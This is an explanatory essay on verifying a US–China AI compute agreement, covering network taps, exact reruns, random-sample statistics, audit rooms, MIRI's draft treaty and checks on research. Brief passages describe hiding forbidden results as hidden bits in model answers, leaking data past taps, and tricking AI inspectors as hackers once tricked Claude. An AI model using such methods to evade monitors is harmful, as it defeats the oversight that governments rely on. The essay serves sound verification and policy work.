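Exact reruns matter because a data centre could do forbidden work and hide the results in ordinary answers. The conference paper *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how much data could be hidden this way. If an approved model, run with the recorded settings, leaves two equally likely choices for each word, the data centre could use each choice to send one hidden bit. A 1,000-word answer could then carry 125 bytes, about enough for one sentence. If the rerun reproduces every word, the answer can carry no hidden data.

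Results might also leak out by radio or along the power lines, bypassing the tap. Cankaya thinks engineers can use filters and jamming to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second, though not stop them altogether. At one kilobit a second, a thief would need about 250 years to extract a model with a terabyte of weights. The thief could still smuggle out the model's advice, because that rate carries nearly 11 megabytes a day, or roughly two million words of text.

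### Where the two designs differ

China's computers in the audit room process American customers' messages and the weights of American models. Even a few leaked bits could matter, so security depends on controlling what leaves the room. Cankaya's design does not rely on any processor that both governments have to trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without changing its layout, and such sabotage is almost impossible to find. Nuclear inspectors tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, both sides need to inspect only basic parts such as the fibre splitter, where one strand of glass touches another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies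 the same principle to the network tap.

Harack and colleagues also describe a scheme based on network hardware, but they consider a quicker option called confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program while hiding its data from the machine's operator and then certifies which program ran. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, can already do this. This option would need less new equipment, but China would have to trust Nvidia's chips, which it already suspects of containing back doors. Cankaya's caution seems right, at least for these two countries.

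The designs also put the audit in different places. Harack and colleagues want a neutral data centre that the two governments would build and guard together, perhaps in a third country. Cankaya keeps the audit in the owner's building, so that secret data never leaves, even in encrypted form. This requires many audit rooms, and he admits that secrets could leak from each one. A neutral centre concentrates that risk in one place, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that there is no publicly known robust solution to its security problems.

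The Oxford report relies more on people. If software found something suspicious, a human assessor could look at the data and pass on only a yes or no. Because the assessor would remember the data, they might have to live and work in isolation for years in the most sensitive cases. Harack and colleagues doubt that such isolation would be workable in most situations. Cankaya avoids it by screening the work with AI systems, which can also check millions of jobs a day. But a clever cheat may be able to trick these systems, much as hackers tricked Claude.

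### Time, cost and missing parts

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install verification hardware outside the AI chips in as little as several months, while the complete scheme would take a few years. Adding features to the chips themselves would also take years, because factories would have to make new chips and owners would have to replace the old ones. They say only that many questions about the cost of the network scheme remain open.

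Cankaya's target is a system that governments could install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, his separate research note, estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% as much as the centre. That is under $1 million for a $10 billion site, compared with $100 million for the 1% target. This estimate leaves out the audit rooms and guards, and it depends on an assumption about how much traffic enters and leaves.

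| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting declared chips | Ordinary inspection methods | Permission to enter |
| Recording traffic | Commercial taps; Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time its traffic | A tap that computes hashes at full speed and satisfies both sides |
| Choosing samples | Standard statistics | Nothing technical |
| Rerunning the work | A demonstration on a small model | Faster software and tests on large models |
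| Auditing in secret | Simpler devices from nuclear inspections | A room that withstands two governments' hackers |
| Judging the purpose of the work | Prototype AI inspectors | Resistance to deception |

Training is harder to monitor than answering requests, because a large training run moves enormous amounts of data between chips. Inspectors could seal the whole cluster as one unit, or tap the internal cables and record random samples of the traffic. Cankaya expects that the internal taps will have to be phased in. That leaves a serious gap, because most proposed treaties target training.

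Only a few small groups seem to be building the missing parts. The hardware company Amodo Design is working on taps and on ways to prove that a computer's memory is empty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes the same approach in *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. According to the page for *Fides*, an open-source version of a tap, Amodo reviewed 17 pieces of engineering the approach needs and found only four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. (These add up to 18, so at least one count must be wrong.) *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post explaining the scheme to lay readers, adds at Cankaya's request that many pieces still need extensive work. Harack and colleagues suggest cash prizes for anyone who finds a flaw in the equipment, which would be a cheap way for a government or a laboratory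 to help.

### What 300 checks can find

Inspectors who reran everything would need about as many computers as the data centre itself. Random checks make the task affordable. If a share *p* of the work segments break the rules and inspectors check *n* segments at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

As in the search for missing chips, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 1% of segments, because the chance that they all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Inspectors need the same 300 checks whether the data centre holds a thousand chips or a million. Rarer violations need more checks, as Cankaya's figures show:

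| Share of work that breaks the rules | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

A small share of a centre's work can still be a lot of computing. In a centre with 100,000 chips like those in the earlier examples, 1% of the work over 90 days is about 3 × 10^24 operations. The owner could also use every chip at once and finish a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, or 0.32% of the 90 days. If China spread 300 checks over the whole period, it would have a 62% chance of hitting that run. With 1,000 checks the chance would be 96%, and with 300 checks every day a hit would be almost certain.

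These figures assume that the software recognises every violation it checks. If it recognises only half, 300 checks find a 1% violation 78% of the time. False alarms may be a bigger problem. If one compliant segment in a thousand fails because of a fault, 300 checks of a compliant data centre will raise at least one alarm 26% of the time. Cankaya wants the two governments to test the system until they know its usual errors, and to agree in advance how an investigation would proceed.

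The small number of checks also makes it more feasible to replace the audit room with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the owner prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly without showing anyone the data. These proofs are very slow to produce. Researchers needed 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. But Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out violations above 0.028% of requests with 95% confidence. Present methods can't reproduce a chip's rounding exactly, and larger models would need more chips. Harack and colleagues considered the technique impractical at scale in 2025, but thought it might overtake the alternatives if it improved quickly.

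Like an inventory of declared chips, these checks would reveal nothing about a site that China didn't know about.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has also written a treaty that such checks would help enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) provides full legal text with a commentary, and is the most complete legal design of the proposals covered here. The treaty is meant to stop every country, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think may take decades.

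The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is above the limit, so a company could not train another model that way, although people could go on using many existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need, and because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

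Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the rate used above, would take around five years to perform 10^24 operations. But they could perform 10^22 in 18 days, so a small laboratory could fairly easily carry out a run that needed approval without asking for it.

Under the draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and other powerful states added if necessary. A technical body would coordinate inspections, but both founders could also carry out their own. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips might replace some of the visits. The council's members would respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and limits on chip exports. If these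 failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project, a measure similar to the sabotage threatened under MAIM.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would lose some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse some of the new powers. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they offer a version that states could introduce in stages.

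The draft has a large gap for weaponised AI because it limits the power of new models rather than what people do with models. The further training that produced ChatBIT took roughly 4 × 10^18 operations by the earlier estimate, about 1/2,500 of the draft's lower threshold. An army could adapt a published model for targeting without asking anyone's permission.

### Why ideas are harder to inspect

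A limit on computing becomes less effective as researchers find ways to do more with less. The draft therefore also restricts research into better AI methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to check that a country is obeying such restrictions. Scher notes that five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not really methods of verification.

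Developing a new AI technique may take very little equipment, unlike running a data centre, which needs power and cooling. Scher cites research by his colleague Peter Barnett, who looked at the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what the draft would let anyone keep without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

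Other facts help the inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Inspectors also have few people to watch, probably tens of thousands worldwide. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut effort on this research to 1–10% of its previous level, since most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative, and it would not apply to a government running a secret project.

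Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most to find secret projects. He suggests offering informants and their families asylum, and paying informants as the American financial regulator does, which gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. For companies that have declared their work, he prefers software that checks their code and reports only violations. Inspectors could also work on site full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. He has less confidence in lie detectors and in signed promises from employees, which a competent cheat could easily arrange.

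One of Scher's better ideas is to examine every large training run for unpublished methods. A secret laboratory might discover such a method with eight chips, but using it in a monitored data centre would expose it. This check fails if the state also has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem of all. Verification will get harder if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, because a copied program is much easier to hide than a team of scientists.

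Checks on research would also give governments an excuse to spy on scientists. Software that searches researchers' files for forbidden work can search for political dissent just as easily. Scher acknowledges the danger and says some of the methods would need extremely careful safeguards.

### Who would do the inspecting

The United States and China have the strongest reason to inspect each other's data centres thoroughly, and each would trust its own inspectors, but neither can count on the other to accept their findings. If China reported a violation in Texas, Americans would suspect that it had invented the charge to slow them down, and other countries would have no independent way to check.

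An international agency could provide an outside judgement and give smaller states a voice, but it would probably move more slowly, and it might struggle to keep secrets if its staff came from many countries. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI needs an agency, though they think institutions are most useful when three or more states must cooperate in complicated ways. An agency could instead check only whether each country has put agreed standards into its own law, as happens in civil aviation. Governments with secrets would like this, but a distrustful rival would learn very little about a particular data centre.

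Shared control looks more promising for the equipment itself. With three groups of computers in the audit room, neither rival could issue a false verdict alone, and a third country could help settle which machine was at fault. The three groups would have to use different hardware and software, or one flaw might let a hacker into all of them. The rivals would also need a third country that they both trusted and that could build secure computers. The draft agreement combines some of these arrangements, with a joint technical body and separate checks by each founder. That is probably the most that Washington and Beijing would accept, but it leaves the final decision with the two states most able to break the rules.

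### Can anyone count a general-purpose technology?

Arms control has worked best with things inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two were hard to tell apart from outside, so inspectors used a detector to measure the neutrons from their warheads. No similar instrument can show whether an AI system will do harm. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, that small laboratories can make important advances, and that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that states could begin with voluntary steps to build confidence.

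Cankaya's system partly answers this objection. It tests whether a declared model produced a declared result, which engineers from both countries can agree on, though it doesn't measure danger. A ban on unapproved models could rely on such a test. When Harack and colleagues judged what states could verify, they also assumed that AI methods would advance rapidly and that training would be spread over many small sites, so their conclusions don't depend on the technology staying the same. But no test can settle which models are safe enough to approve in the first place. A cap on training operations avoids that question only by using size as a rough substitute for danger.

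### Military secrets and harmless-looking work

Generals will object to letting a rival's equipment near their computers. But if the agreement exempts military data centres, each state can move its forbidden work into them. Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect each container at a joint facility, and its owner would then hide it while monitoring devices inside kept reporting. A rival might still locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and seeing exactly when the sensors reacted. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, and a general staff seems unlikely to agree to it soon. A more realistic first agreement might cover only the training of large models at known sites and leave the military's everyday use of AI alone.

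Even with complete access to the computing, inspectors could not tell what it was for. They would have the same difficulty as Anthropic in telling a hacker's requests from a security tester's. Software that sorts satellite pictures of ships can serve a coastguard or a missile battery. Inspectors could require the operator to identify its customers and limit the riskiest abilities to approved ones, which would help against criminals but much less when the customer is the state's own army. Once an army has copied a model into a drone, the data centre's records no longer show what the model does.

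### After a failed inspection

Cankaya relies on the rule that a state hoping to cheat in secret will hold back if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds what it expects to gain. If cheating is worth 100 and inspectors have a 95% chance of finding it, the loss from getting caught must be more than about 105. Even if detection were certain, the loss would have to exceed 100, so better inspection can't make up for a weak penalty. The Soviet Union suffered little when others learned of its biological weapons. The United States and China are both harder to punish today than most countries, and in MIRI's draft they would also sit on the council that decides the punishment.

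Harack and colleagues try to build part of the penalty into the inspection. When a training run ended, the data centre would lock the finished model with two keys, one from each government. The owner could use the model only after it passed inspection and the rival released its key. This is clever because the owner would bear the delay if the inspection raised questions. A rival could also withhold its key out of spite, but it would have to expect the same treatment for its own models.

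An owner that left the agreement would lose the locked model but keep its chips. With 100,000 of them, it could repeat a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Keeping some of each side's chips in a neutral country would make leaving less attractive, since the owner could not take those chips home. The more chips the two governments put there, the more each would lose by leaving, but neither is likely to leave many of its best chips where it can't defend them.
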